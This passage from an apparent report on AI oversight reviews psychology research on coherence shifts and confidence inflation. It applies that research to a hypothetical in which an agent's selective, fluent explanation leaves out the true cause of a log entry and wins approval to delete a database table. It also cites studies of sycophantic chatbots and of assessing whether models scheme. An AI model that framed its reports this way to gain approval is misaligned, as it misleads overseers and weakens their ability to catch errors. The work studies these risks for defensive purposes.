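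How far a rating moves may depend on how much people trusted the evidence to begin with. In *Cognitive and Cue-Related Determinants for the Existence and Strength of Coherence Shifts*, Scharf, Forst and colleagues had people choose between holiday destinations using forecasts from several weather apps. Their preliminary results show larger shifts for the apps that people had trusted less at the start, and none for apps that did not favour one destination over another. If oversight works the same way, the ambiguous log entry should be easier to explain away than a source the overseer already trusts. Getting people to deliberate instead of choosing intuitively did not change the size of the shifts.

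### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments used university students, and the early samples were small, with only 19 people in Experiment 2. Later samples were larger, and Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, recruited adults of various ages through a website. In one study, 183 people decided whether to buy an engagement gift for a couple who might not stay together. In another, 334 people judged a murder case. In both studies, people's evaluations of the facts shifted towards their decision. The researchers told some people in the gift study that the task would reveal their social intelligence, hoping to make them think harder, but this did not change the size of the shift.

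One prediction clearly failed in the study of the couple. Read and colleagues expected general beliefs, such as the belief that people who end several long relationships have a problem with commitment, to shift along with the facts, but general beliefs shifted only in the murder case. The effect on specific evidence is more dependable, and it appeared in every experiment described here, including the German ones. Many of those experiments come from a small group of researchers who share a theory. They attribute the shifts to constraint satisfaction, a process in which linked beliefs adjust one another, in both directions, until they settle into a stable pattern. Russo's work is helpful because it reached similar findings by a different method.

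The cases are a more serious limitation for oversight. Researchers wrote them to be ambiguous, so that reasonable people would disagree, and Simon and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to simple choices or to cases where the evidence clearly favors one side. Much of what an agent asks permission to do is routine and easy to judge, so the results apply best to the harder requests, where the evidence conflicts and an overseer is most needed.

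The Quest case also had no correct verdict, so although students who re-rated the arguments violated a standard of good reasoning, nobody can say that they reached the wrong decision as a result. Simon and Read regard the underlying process as mostly useful because it lets people reach a conclusion from many conflicting clues. They expect it to mislead when a false or overweighted consideration dominates a person's picture of the problem. A fluent explanation of the wrong answer could mislead an overseer in this way, but the experiments on jurors, shoppers and holidaymakers can't show how often that happens.

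The shifts also seem to fade over time. Engel and Glöckner cite research in which they disappeared, and suggest that a cooling-off period might remove the bias from an assigned role. This is a little surprising given Experiment 2, where Smith's supporters still tended to misremember their original ratings a week after the verdict. But a current opinion could return to normal while the memory of an old one stayed distorted. A delay might help an overseer who can review the decision the next day, before the agent acts on it. It would not help the shop in the database case if the agent deleted the table as soon as the overseer approved.

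## How a change in one judgment spreads to linked beliefs

An overseer who stops worrying about the log entry may also start to trust the untested backup more. Holyoak and Simon explain changes of this kind with a constraint-satisfaction network, a small computer model in which beliefs strengthen or weaken one another until their strengths stop changing.

### How the network works

Reading offers a simple example. Simon and Read show three smudged marks. The first and last could each be a B or a D, and the middle one could be an E or an F. Although eight combinations are possible, readers see the word "bed". The marks suggest the word, and seeing the word then makes the first mark look like a B, the middle one like an E and the last like a D.

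In the network, each belief or possible decision is a node, and a number called its activation represents how strongly the person accepts it. Positive links join nodes that support each other, and negative links join nodes that conflict. Every link works in both directions, so an argument that supports a verdict also gains support from that verdict.

The computer recalculates all the activations in repeated cycles. For each node, it multiplies the activation of every neighbour by the weight of the link between them, then adds up the results to get the node's net input. Holyoak and Simon used an updating rule from a 1981 model of letter and word recognition by the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart. If the net input to node *i* is positive, its activation *a* changes by

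$$\Delta a_i = (\text{max} - a_i)\,\text{net}_i - \text{decay}\,(a_i - \text{rest})$$

and otherwise by

$$\Delta a_i = (a_i - \text{min})\,\text{net}_i - \text{decay}\,(a_i - \text{rest})$$

*The Activation Function*, a page of notes on neural networks, treats a node at its maximum activation as complete belief, a node at its minimum as complete disbelief, and a node at rest as "I don't know". Net input pushes a node's activation towards one of the limits, and has less effect the closer the activation gets to that limit. Decay pulls the activation back towards rest. The network has settled when the activations stop changing.

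Settling increases the network's coherence. Simon and Read calculate coherence by multiplying together the two activations and the link weight for each linked pair of nodes, then adding up the results. The total is high when supporting beliefs rise or fall together and rival beliefs move in opposite directions.

Holyoak and Simon used these settings to simulate a person judging the Quest libel case:

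| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Link between an argument and the verdict it supports | .10 |
| Link between two rival arguments | -.10 |
| Link between the two verdicts | -.20 |
| Decay | .05 |
| Cycles of updating | 50 |

Holyoak and Simon also gave the simulated person some weak prior opinions. Before the case, the activations ranged from -.28 to .18 and did not favour either side overall. The lowest was for the claim that the law should regulate speech on the internet. They then added the links that the case creates and ran another 50 cycles. The verdict for Smith rose to .92, and the simulated person accepted all of Smith's arguments and firmly rejected all of Quest's. The mild initial dislike of regulation was enough to produce this result. The updating is partly random, so some runs of the same network end with a verdict for Quest.

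### A small network for the database change

The same settings can show how a belief spreads in the database case. Suppose the agent's explanation makes only one claim, A, that the old billing system left the log entry. It never mentions claim B, that last night's backup will restore. Both claims support approval, and each has a rival that supports rejection. The rival to A is that a program still in use left the log entry, and the rival to B is that the backup will not restore. There is no link between A and B.

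Claim A starts at .10 because the overseer finds the statement slightly convincing, and every other node starts at 0. All the nodes update together, and their values stay between -1 and 1, with a resting value of 0. This is an illustrative calculation, not one of Holyoak and Simon's simulations.

| Cycle | A: old billing system left the log entry | B: backup will restore | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
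| 0 | .100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | .095 | 0 | .010 | 0 |
| 2 | .092 | .001 | .019 | -.003 |
| 3 | .091 | .003 | .028 | -.009 |
| 10 | .131 | .048 | .139 | -.121 |
| Settled | .77 | .77 | .87 | -.87 |

On cycle 1, "approve" receives .10 × .10 from claim A and rises to .010. Claim B stays at 0 because "approve" was still at 0 when the cycle began. On cycle 2, claim B receives .10 × .010 from "approve" and rises to .001. It rises only because it supports the same decision as claim A, not because the overseer has learned anything about the backup.

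Support also flows back to Claim A, where it started. Claim A decays for the first few cycles but rises above its original .10 by cycle 7, without any new information about the log entry. It rises because "Approve" now supports it and its weakening rival no longer suppresses it. The network has almost settled by cycle 50, with both claims equally strong.

The coherence score rises from 0 to about .53. A mirror-image network, with "reject" at .87 and the opposite claims accepted, would have the same score, so we cannot tell from the score which decision is right. The result also depends on a narrow lead. If the claim that the backup will not restore had started at .11 instead of 0, the same rules would have led to rejection.

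These figures end up extreme because nothing outside the network holds any belief in place, so they don't forecast how far an overseer's ratings would move. Simon and Read expect firmly held beliefs to resist pressure from linked beliefs and weakly held ones to give way. If an overseer had searched the shop's code and found the tax report, a tidy story could not easily shift the resulting belief.

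### Changing one fact about the defendant

The network model predicts that changing one belief will change others that are only indirectly connected to it. Holyoak and Simon tested this in Experiment 3, again with the Quest case. They gave 32 students a version in which Smith had a history of honest, constructive criticism of companies he had invested in. Another 32 read that he had a history of harming and libelling companies. The rest of the case was the same. As before, positive ratings favour Quest and negative ones favour Smith.

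| | Honest Smith | Unscrupulous Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts for Quest | 28% | 78% |
| Rating of Smith's motive | -2.75 | 1.83 |
| Average rating of the other points, before the case | .01 | -.27 |
| Average rating of the other points, after the verdict | -.71 | .93 |

The effect on motive was expected, since Smith's past conduct is evidence about his intentions, so the prediction concerned the other five points. After the verdict, the two groups differed reliably on whether the message was true, what had caused Quest's collapse, and whether Smith had broken the company rule. The result on the rule comes from only 36 students, because a clerical error omitted the first-round question about it from some booklets.

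Ratings did not differ significantly on whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system (p = .12) or on whether the law should regulate speech there (p = .28), though both moved in the predicted direction. These two results matter because Smith's history is irrelevant to both questions. In a later summary of the experiment, Simon and Read reported that changing Smith's history altered ratings of all five points. The separate tests clearly support this for only three, and on those three a sensible reader might also have changed their mind.

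The students then judged a second case, in which employees of an internet company, Infoscience, claimed a larger bonus. Their contract tied the bonus to what similar local firms paid, so the two sides argued about whether Infoscience was more like the local newspaper or the local telephone company. They also argued about whether the profits were due to the employees or to a new computer system. Holyoak and Simon varied which side used which comparison, so a general sympathy for companies could not explain any carry-over from the first case.

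Verdicts in the second case did not differ reliably between students who had read about the unscrupulous Smith and those who had read about the honest one. The side that compared Infoscience to a newspaper won 66% of verdicts in the first group and 50% in the second. In a group of 16 who had not read the Quest case, the figure was 63%. But students who had favoured the newspaper comparison in the first case tended to favour it again in the second (a correlation of .45). Even students' views on who deserved credit for the profits differed slightly depending on which Smith they had read about.

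To trace the whole route, Holyoak and Simon used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that tests how well a proposed set of causal arrows fits the correlations in the data. The longest route had six steps:

1. Smith's history affects the rating of his motive.
2. The motive affects the Quest verdict.
3. The verdict affects the choice between newspaper and telephone.
4. That choice carries over to Infoscience.
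5. It affects the Infoscience verdict.
6. That verdict affects who gets credit for the profits.

The strength of an indirect effect is the product of the strengths of the links along the way. It was .35 after two steps and .04 after six, and the six-step effect was statistically significant but tiny. The difference between the groups' ratings of who deserved credit was equivalent to a correlation of roughly .25 (calculated from the published test). That is more than such a weak chain would produce, so chance or some other route probably explains part of the difference.

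### Could Smith's credibility explain it?

Perhaps students who read about the unscrupulous Smith stopped believing anything he argued. His history would then directly lower their belief in each of his arguments, and the change would not need to spread through the verdict. Holyoak and Simon tested three models of this explanation. The first had direct arrows from Smith's history to all the factual points. The second added arrows to free speech and to the choice of comparison. The third was the same as the second, except that the verdict influenced the comparison rather than the reverse.

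None of the three fitted well. On an index where 1 is a perfect fit and values above .90 usually count as good, the best of them scored .85, while Holyoak and Simon's final coherence model scored .98. But after seeing the data, they had improved their model by adding a link between the truth of the message and the cause of the collapse. Before that change it scored .90, and a stricter test rejected it too. The evidence still favours the coherence model, though by less than the final scores suggest.

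The analysis also had only 64 students, too few to estimate the parameters a two-way model needs, so it modeled influence in one direction only. It therefore supports the idea that influence passes through the verdict, but does not directly test the two-way influence that defines the network.

Simon, Stenstrom and Read found a similar spread in a much larger experiment, reported in *The Coherence Effect*. They analysed data from 538 people who judged a man accused of killing a security guard during a theft. An eyewitness who identified him was either "absolutely certain" or "not certain at all". Guilty verdicts rose from 34.6% with the uncertain witness to 60.9% with the certain one. On a scale from -5 to 5, agreement with the other evidence of guilt rose from -.66 to .18, and agreement with the evidence of innocence fell from 1.05 to .19. Participants who heard the certain witness also felt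 angrier at the defendant and less sympathetic towards him. The changes in how people rated the other evidence were reliable but small, accounting for about 3% of the variation between participants.

Smith's credibility cannot explain this result, because the experiment changed the certainty of a witness who had nothing to do with the fingerprint or the alibi. The experiment does not show whether people were wrong to change those ratings.

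### Six ratings that count as two

Organisations often ask overseers to score an output on several criteria, partly so that a mistake on one will not decide the result. This works best when each score adds new information. If one favourable judgment raises all the other scores, they will agree largely because of that single impression.

The correlations in Experiment 1 show roughly how much less independent the students' ratings of the six points became. Before the students read the Quest case, the average correlation among the ratings was about .06, so a student's view on one point revealed little about the rest. After the verdict, the average was .42.

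A standard formula converts these correlations into an equivalent number of independent ratings. If *n* ratings have equal variances and an average correlation of *r*, their average is as stable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent ratings. For the six points, this gives 6 / (1 + 5 × .06), or about 4.6, before the case. Afterwards it gives 6 / (1 + 5 × .42), or about 1.9. Holyoak and Simon did not make this calculation, but their Experiment 3 gives a similar answer. Leaving out Smith's motive, the five remaining ratings were worth about 4.1 independent ones before the case and 1.8 after it.

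The murder study had a similar result. Simon and colleagues report the internal consistency of four ratings of the evidence. Their figures imply that the average correlation between the ratings rose from about zero at the start to .43 after the verdict, when the four ratings were equivalent to about 1.75 independent ones.

These are only approximations, because the correlations describe differences between people, whereas an overseer's form records one person's scores. Some correlation may also be justified, since points in the same case bear on one another. Still, six favourable scores from someone who has settled on a story may deserve little more weight than two.

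Combining related evidence is also a problem in AI safety research. Bowkis and colleagues consider a safety assessment that combines many studies to estimate whether a new model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). In their example, an AI agent writes ten papers that each suggest the new model is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be far too confident, because if the theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong.

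They argue that current proposals for scalable oversight have no good way to handle this. These proposals help people supervise work they could not judge unaided, usually by breaking a hard question into easier ones. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue and a person judges a disputed step. Combining the answers is easy if the argument is a chain of deductions, because the conclusion holds if every step does, but it is much harder when each answer is a probability and the errors tend to occur together.

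Bowkis and colleagues attribute these shared errors to the agents' common training, to biases that human reviewers share, and to common research methods. They do not discuss coherence shifts, which could also cause such errors within a single reviewer's judgments. If one person answers all the smaller questions while knowing which conclusion they bear on, the answers may become correlated even when the evidence is not. Dividing up the question would then help less than it appears to, unless the reviewer could keep the judgments separate.

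One aid they suggest is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which some safety engineers already use. To account for coherence shifts, the diagram would have to include the reviewer as well as the evidence. They also warn that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. The formula for independent ratings uses only correlations between pairs, so it would miss that dependence.

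### When it is reasonable for beliefs to move together

Re-rating one piece of evidence because of another is often reasonable. In the murder study, the defendant had an alibi. A manager saw him at his child's swimming event about 40 minutes after the crime, and the drive usually took 45. Testimony from an eyewitness who is certain makes guilt more likely, and if the defendant was guilty, he must have made the drive in time. A careful juror could therefore become more willing to believe that the drive was possible. Simon and colleagues, however, describe the items of evidence as independent of one another, so they attribute the spread of changes between items to coherence.

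The juror would be wrong to then treat the easier drive as new evidence of guilt, because the witness's certainty would count twice, once directly and once through the alibi. A correct Bayesian calculation avoids this by tracking the source of each piece of support. The network in the database example doesn't track sources, so claim A rose above its starting value without any new information.

Whether beliefs should move together also depends on what connects them. Guilt is a past fact that could have left several traces, so a juror who learns about one can learn something about the others. Approval is a decision and leaves no such traces. If the old billing system did leave the log entry, that is some reason to believe the colleague who thinks billing has moved, because one event would explain both the entry and the colleague's belief. It is no reason to believe that the backup will restore,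 because the log entry and the backup are connected only in that both bear on whether to approve.

Simon and Read propose three norms as informal guides for telling sound reasoning from biased reasoning. A single shift can violate more than one of them.

| Norm | What it requires | A breach in the database case |
|---|---|---|
| Justified backing | Base conclusions only on relevant considerations, given their proper weight | Approving because the explanation is pleasant to read |
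| Invariance | Change a rating only when something logically relevant changes | Trusting the backup more because the log entry now seems harmless |
| Directionality | Reason from evidence to conclusion, not back again | Dismissing last year's incident because approval seems right |

An old study shows why coherence alone cannot determine which belief should change. Participants read about Bob, who thinks Jim is stupid, then admires some poems and discovers that Jim wrote them. Asked how Bob would react, 46% expected him to think better of Jim, and 29% expected him to think less of the poems. Either change would make Bob's beliefs fit together, but only the first is reasonable, since the poems are evidence of Jim's ability, while Jim's reputation should not affect the quality of a poem.

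The norm of directionality seems too strict if applied literally, because it would forbid the juror's sound inference from probable guilt to a possible drive. Invariance is more useful for an overseer because it allows the story about billing to add weight to the colleague's comment but not to the backup.

Simon and Read hold that their account is compatible with Bayesian reasoning. They suggest that the brain can only approximate Bayes' rule, because a full calculation would take too much time and effort. On their view, Bayesian models describe what a good reasoner should compute, while the network describes how the brain might do it, including the errors that result. They cite work in which simple constraint-satisfaction networks came close to the rational answer. The quality of the answer then depends largely on whether the network's links reflect real relevance.

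Some changes in linked beliefs are hard to defend as sensible updating. Simon and Read describe experiments in which people chose between two jobs. When the researchers added that one office was in a fun part of town, more people chose that job, and they also changed how they valued its salary, holidays and office size, even though the location gave them no information about these. In another experiment, people judged whether a student had cheated in an exam. Those who learned that a drunk driver had killed her brother months earlier were less likely to find her guilty, and they interpreted the evidence more favourably to her. Sympathy has no bearing on whether she cheated, though it might justify a lighter penalty.

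The objection therefore explains part of the spread, and probably a good deal of it in criminal cases, where the evidence concerns a single event. It explains less in choices between options, where the features are largely unrelated. Approving an agent's action combines both situations, because some of the evidence shares a cause and some is related only through the decision.

### Where the links come from

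Holyoak and Simon's simulation shows that a network of this kind can produce the pattern they observed, but they did not try to match their participants' ratings in detail. Simon and Read report a closer test using the cheating case, where the nodes' activations correlated at .68 with people's average ratings. This result is encouraging, but researchers had again decided in advance which beliefs to include in the network and how to connect them.

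Other models can produce coherence shifts too. In *The dynamics of bidirectional thought* (2016), Bhatia uses a simpler network with two layers, one for the cues a person notices and one for the possible responses. Cues affect how the person evaluates the responses, and the responses affect which cues the person considers. Bhatia shows mathematically that this can account for coherence shifts, and also for anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it. Coherence shifts alone therefore can't confirm the details of Holyoak and Simon's model. The difference could matter in practice, because an overseer who leans towards approval might re-rate the log entry as harmless or might stop thinking about it. A form that asked for a rating of the log entry would bring it back to mind but might not undo a changed interpretation.

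Holyoak and Simon acknowledge that their model does not explain how a person builds the network. They assumed a structure that they thought a typical reader would form. This is a serious gap for AI oversight, because an explanation could have the most influence while the overseer is building the network. The agent can mention some claims and leave others out. If its explanation never mentions the tax report and the overseer does not think of it, the network has no node for the true cause of the log entry, and settling cannot add one.

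An explanation can also lead an overseer to link claims. In the small database network, claim B gained only .001, and not until cycle 2, because it had no direct link to claim A. Suppose the agent had written that the team planned the whole clean-up carefully, retiring the billing system and preparing a backup first. If this persuaded the overseer to link the claims directly with a weight of .10, claim B would reach .010 on cycle 1. Claim B would gain ten times as much support even though the agent's explanation includes no test of the backup.

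Simon and Read similarly predict that a story makes biased conclusions more likely, because it ties its parts together more tightly and gives activation more paths along which to spread. They also suggest that fluent material may have more influence because it stands out. Both ideas are proposals for future research, and neither is specifically about AI explanations.

An overseer who discovers that the agent was wrong about the log entry can start worrying about the entry again. If the overseer also came to trust the backup more, that added trust might remain, since they may not remember where it came from.

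## Why a coherent account raises confidence

The students who judged the Quest libel case disagreed about the verdict, but most were confident in their own. Holyoak and Simon asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how confident they were of having reached the best possible verdict. In Experiment 1 the verdicts split 26 to 22, yet 75% of the students chose one of the top two levels and only 5% chose one of the bottom two. If one verdict was better than the other, at most 26 of the 48 students chose it, so at least ten of the 36 highly confident students chose the worse one.

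Confidence also rose without new evidence. Among students who had to delay their verdict and then kept to their first leaning, average confidence rose from 3.36 at the leaning to 3.91 at the verdict. Their answers didn't change, so their accuracy can't have improved, and the rise fits the definition of confidence inflation. Part of the rise may still be reasonable, since people should be less sure while they expect another judge's ruling. Students who went straight to a verdict averaged 3.86, so asking twice did not raise confidence.

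The students' ratings of the arguments had already settled by the time they were leaning one way, so growing coherence can't easily explain this last rise in confidence, though it may explain why their confidence was already fairly high.

### How a close case comes to feel clear

Constraint satisfaction could explain why people are so confident when the evidence is divided. Suppose people feel sure of a decision when it is far ahead of its rival. In the small network for the database change, giving one claim a starting value of .10 was enough to move approval to .87 and rejection to -.87.

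The final values don't reflect the size of the original lead. The network would have reached the same values about ten cycles later if the claim had started at .01, and sooner if it had started at .50. An overseer whose confidence depended on the final values would therefore be equally confident whether the original lead was small or large.

In a Bayesian calculation, making one piece of evidence slightly stronger raises confidence only slightly. Suppose three independent pieces of evidence each double the odds that a change is safe, and three others each halve them. Starting from even odds, the probability stays at 50%. If one of the favourable pieces multiplies the odds by 2.2 instead of 2, the probability rises to just over 52%.

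Real beliefs change less freely than those in the small network, and Holyoak and Simon did not use their simulation to predict confidence ratings. They make the weaker claim that their findings, in which people disagreed on the verdict but were individually confident, are consistent with constraint satisfaction.

Research on job choices has the same gap. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) write that the shift in people's ratings towards their chosen offer "presumably" increases confidence, but they did not test the link. Confidence averaged between 3.6 and 3.8 out of 5. The shifts had disappeared within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups followed over a short delay, and after a week in a separate experiment. The researchers did not ask about confidence again, so it could have faded too or outlasted the shifts. An overseer who records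 a confidence score straight after deciding does so when their ratings are most one-sided.

### Confidence without biased weighing

People can also become too confident while weighing each piece of evidence correctly, if someone has selected the evidence to fit a conclusion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work this out for a person who tells a chatbot their current hypothesis and gets back examples that fit it. Let *h* be any hypothesis, *d*₀ the person's first data and *d*₁ the chatbot's example. If the chatbot generates *d*₁ from a hypothesis that the person picked in proportion to their beliefs, then on average

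$$E[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Each person keeps receiving examples that fit one hypothesis and grows more certain of it, but the population as a whole gets no closer to the truth. Their only mistake is to assume that the examples are a fair sample.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to guess a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three had to be even. After each guess, a chatbot supplied another set. Only 5.9% of people using an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot raised confidence about as much as one instructed to be agreeable. The confidence comparison is a little uncertain because 16.1% of the random-set group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses.

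This experiment studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. Its participants supplied the hypotheses, whereas an agent explaining its own work starts from its own conclusion. The selection problem could still arise, because an overseer may treat six well-chosen details as six independent observations. The overseer would then need a fuller sample of the evidence, because weighing those details carefully would not help.

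### Easy reading and confident wording

Fluency and confident wording can also raise confidence, and neither depends on coherence. The sentence "Nothing uses this table, I am certain" is easy to read and sounds sure, but it doesn't explain the evidence. A coherent account can be clumsily written, and it can express doubt even when the writing is polished.

The evidence on fluency is mixed. In a 1999 experiment by Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz, people were slightly more likely to judge a statement true when its colour made it easy to read. A related idea, that hard-to-read text makes people think more carefully, has not held up. Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people solved more trick mathematics problems in a hard-to-read font. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined that experiment with 16 attempts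 to repeat it and found no effect on the number of correct answers. Organisations should therefore not expect hard-to-read formatting to make overseers more careful.

Those experiments varied fonts and colours, which matter less in oversight than the quality of the prose. Pennington and Hastie's order experiment is more relevant, but it could not separate the effects of fluency and coherence. None of this work isolates the effect of fluent writing on an overseer's confidence. Studies of AI explanations have mostly varied length, detail and confident wording instead.

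### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers judge confidence by two standards, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated overseer is right about 80% of the time when they are 80% sure. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

A common measure of poor calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *N* judgments into *M* bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin *B*, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

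$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\right|$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect. Researchers often measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives .5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose that 70 of 100 outputs are right. A reviewer who gives every output 70% confidence has a calibration error of zero but an AUC of .5, so their ratings don't help find the 30 mistakes. A second reviewer gives 99% to each right output and 95% to each wrong one. Their AUC is a perfect 1, but their average confidence is almost 98% when accuracy is 70%. Teaching the second reviewer to be less confident would improve calibration without changing discrimination. The first reviewer is already calibrated but needs better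 evidence to tell right outputs from wrong ones.

AI models can have the same mismatch between confidence and knowledge. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

### What models know and what users think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, applied both measures to people reading AI explanations. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, and each question came with a model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its internal probabilities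 and did not show to participants.

| | Calibration error (lower is better) | Discrimination, AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5:** internal confidence | .104 | .751 |
| People, ordinary explanations | .264 | .589 |
| People, wording matched to internal confidence | .150 | .694 |
| **PaLM2:** internal confidence | .154 | .746 |
| People, ordinary explanations | .291 | .602 |
| People, wording matched to internal confidence | .225 | .652 |
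| **GPT-4o:** internal confidence | .141 | .781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | .165 | .593 |
| People, wording matched to internal confidence | .111 | .689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination), although the models' internal confidence was much more informative about which were right. With these explanations, people's calibration was far better for GPT-4o than for GPT-3.5, but their discrimination was almost identical.

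Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. GPT-4o had answered 85% correctly in the larger set of trivia questions. People who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident on the harder selection. The choice of questions does not explain why people had trouble telling the models' correct answers from their incorrect ones.

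In a second experiment, the researchers varied both the length and the wording of the explanations. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest responses gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident after short explanations than after these answer-only responses, and more confident still after long ones. The extra text did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination scores averaged .54 for long explanations and .57 for answer-only responses.

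This is good evidence of confidence inflation, but it doesn't identify the cause. A long explanation takes more effort to read, so fluency doesn't straightforwardly explain the result. It also contains more reasons, which could make the account more coherent, or people may take length as a sign of knowledge. Steyvers and colleagues favour the last interpretation, but they didn't ask participants to rate separate pieces of evidence, so the experiment can't rule out coherence.

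The model's wording also had a strong effect on people's confidence, which was lowest when the model said it was not sure, higher when it said it was "somewhat sure", and highest when it said it was sure. The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and both measures improved, as the table shows. They chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence to give good results on the same data, which may exaggerate the improvement. For GPT-3.5, however, the average over all possible cut-offs was still better than with ordinary explanations.

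In the exam tasks, where participants also chose an answer themselves, matching the wording improved their discrimination but did not change their accuracy. They could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one. An overseer who can pass doubtful cases to an expert could still use that knowledge.

Matching words to confidence also depends on the model estimating its own accuracy well. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an average confidence of 88% but got 79% right, and that their confidence changed less with difficulty than their accuracy did. It suggests that training on human preferences could make this worse if people prefer confident answers. Steyvers and colleagues similarly suggest that such training may lead models to write long, persuasive explanations, since people tend to prefer detail. They also suggest that once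 a model has committed to an answer, it generates whatever text makes that answer look likely, much as people come to overrate an option they have chosen.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Confident wording may also make people check less. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI judgment each about a moral scenario with a picture, along with the model's step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. They also randomly varied the tone, using words such as "might" to hedge and "definitely" to sound confident.

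| Reasoning or tone | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Hedged tone | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | 47.0% |
| Confident tone | 40.5% |

People noticed contradictions far more often than missing steps. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but they have to work out what a missing step would have been. The false explanation in the database case has such a gap, because it never mentions the tax report. Park and colleagues found gaps in 56% to 68% of the reasoning samples they examined from six models. Some of the omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to state, in which case readers were not careless to accept the gaps.

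The confident tone reduced reports of errors but barely changed agreement with the verdict or trust in the system. The error-reporting rates for each tone seem to combine sound and flawed reasoning, because they average about 46%, whereas people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed cases alone. If so, confident wording might have made people less willing to report any error, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. The experiment did not measure how confident participants felt in their own judgments, so it provides evidence about checking and only indirect evidence about confidence inflation.

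A moderately confident explanation can persuade more than a highly confident one. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to rate how strongly they believed factual claims and opinions, before and after reading an AI response. They varied the tone separately from the number of facts, statistics and citations. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Highly confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but were less likely to make them change sides. An agent that gives many details and admits a little doubt might therefore influence an overseer more than one that claims to be certain.

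Hedging helps most when it appears in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged whether a worker in a puzzle task had placed the right piece. Hedged messages lowered the worker's apparent confidence from 85.5 to 58.5 out of 100, and people became better at telling correct moves from mistakes. They also accepted fewer of the correct moves, 73.7% instead of 79.0%. In an exploratory condition with 42 people, hedges appeared when a measure of uncertainty passed a threshold. Apparent confidence fell about as far, to 56.6, but people's ability to tell correct moves from mistakes did not improve as much.

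### When explanations do not inflate confidence

Explanations do not raise confidence in every experiment. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with none. On a seven-point scale, people's average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 and 5.70 with the explanations and 5.78 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. People were more confident when the AI's stated certainty was high, which again suggests that signals of certainty can raise confidence even when explanations do not.

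Confidence can also rise for good reason. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models were more confident than a control group and also performed better. Both groups were overconfident, but the group with access was better calibrated. However, those novices used the models to do a task and did not review finished work.

The clearest test of whether an explanation's content matters used AI models in place of human readers. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 judged forecasts of a household's electricity use with and without written explanations. Over five experiments and 2,730 judgments, the explanations raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy. A comparison with placebo text indicated that the rise came from the presence of text rather than its content.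 The effect was uneven. In one experiment, adding an explanation to the full data moved average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92 out of 5, which was not a reliable change. These results matter where AI models do the first round of checking, but people may not respond in the same way.

### An 80% rule

Slightly inflated confidence can matter a great deal when an organisation uses confidence to decide what gets a second look. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer who starts out perfectly calibrated checks 1,000 AI outputs and escalates any below 80% confidence to an expert. The AI system then starts attaching explanations that raise the reviewer's confidence in every output by 10 percentage points without changing the outputs' accuracy.

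| Confidence at first | Outputs | Wrong outputs | Decision at first | Decision after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | Escalate | Escalate |
| 60% | 150 | 60 | Escalate | Escalate |
| 70% | 250 | 75 | Escalate | Pass |
| 80% | 300 | 60 | Pass | Pass |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | Pass | Pass |

At first, 80 wrong outputs pass. After the rise, the 250 outputs that used to score 70% score 80%, so they pass too. Of these, 75 are wrong, which almost doubles the total to 155. The organisation might even welcome the change, because escalations have halved from 500 to 250.

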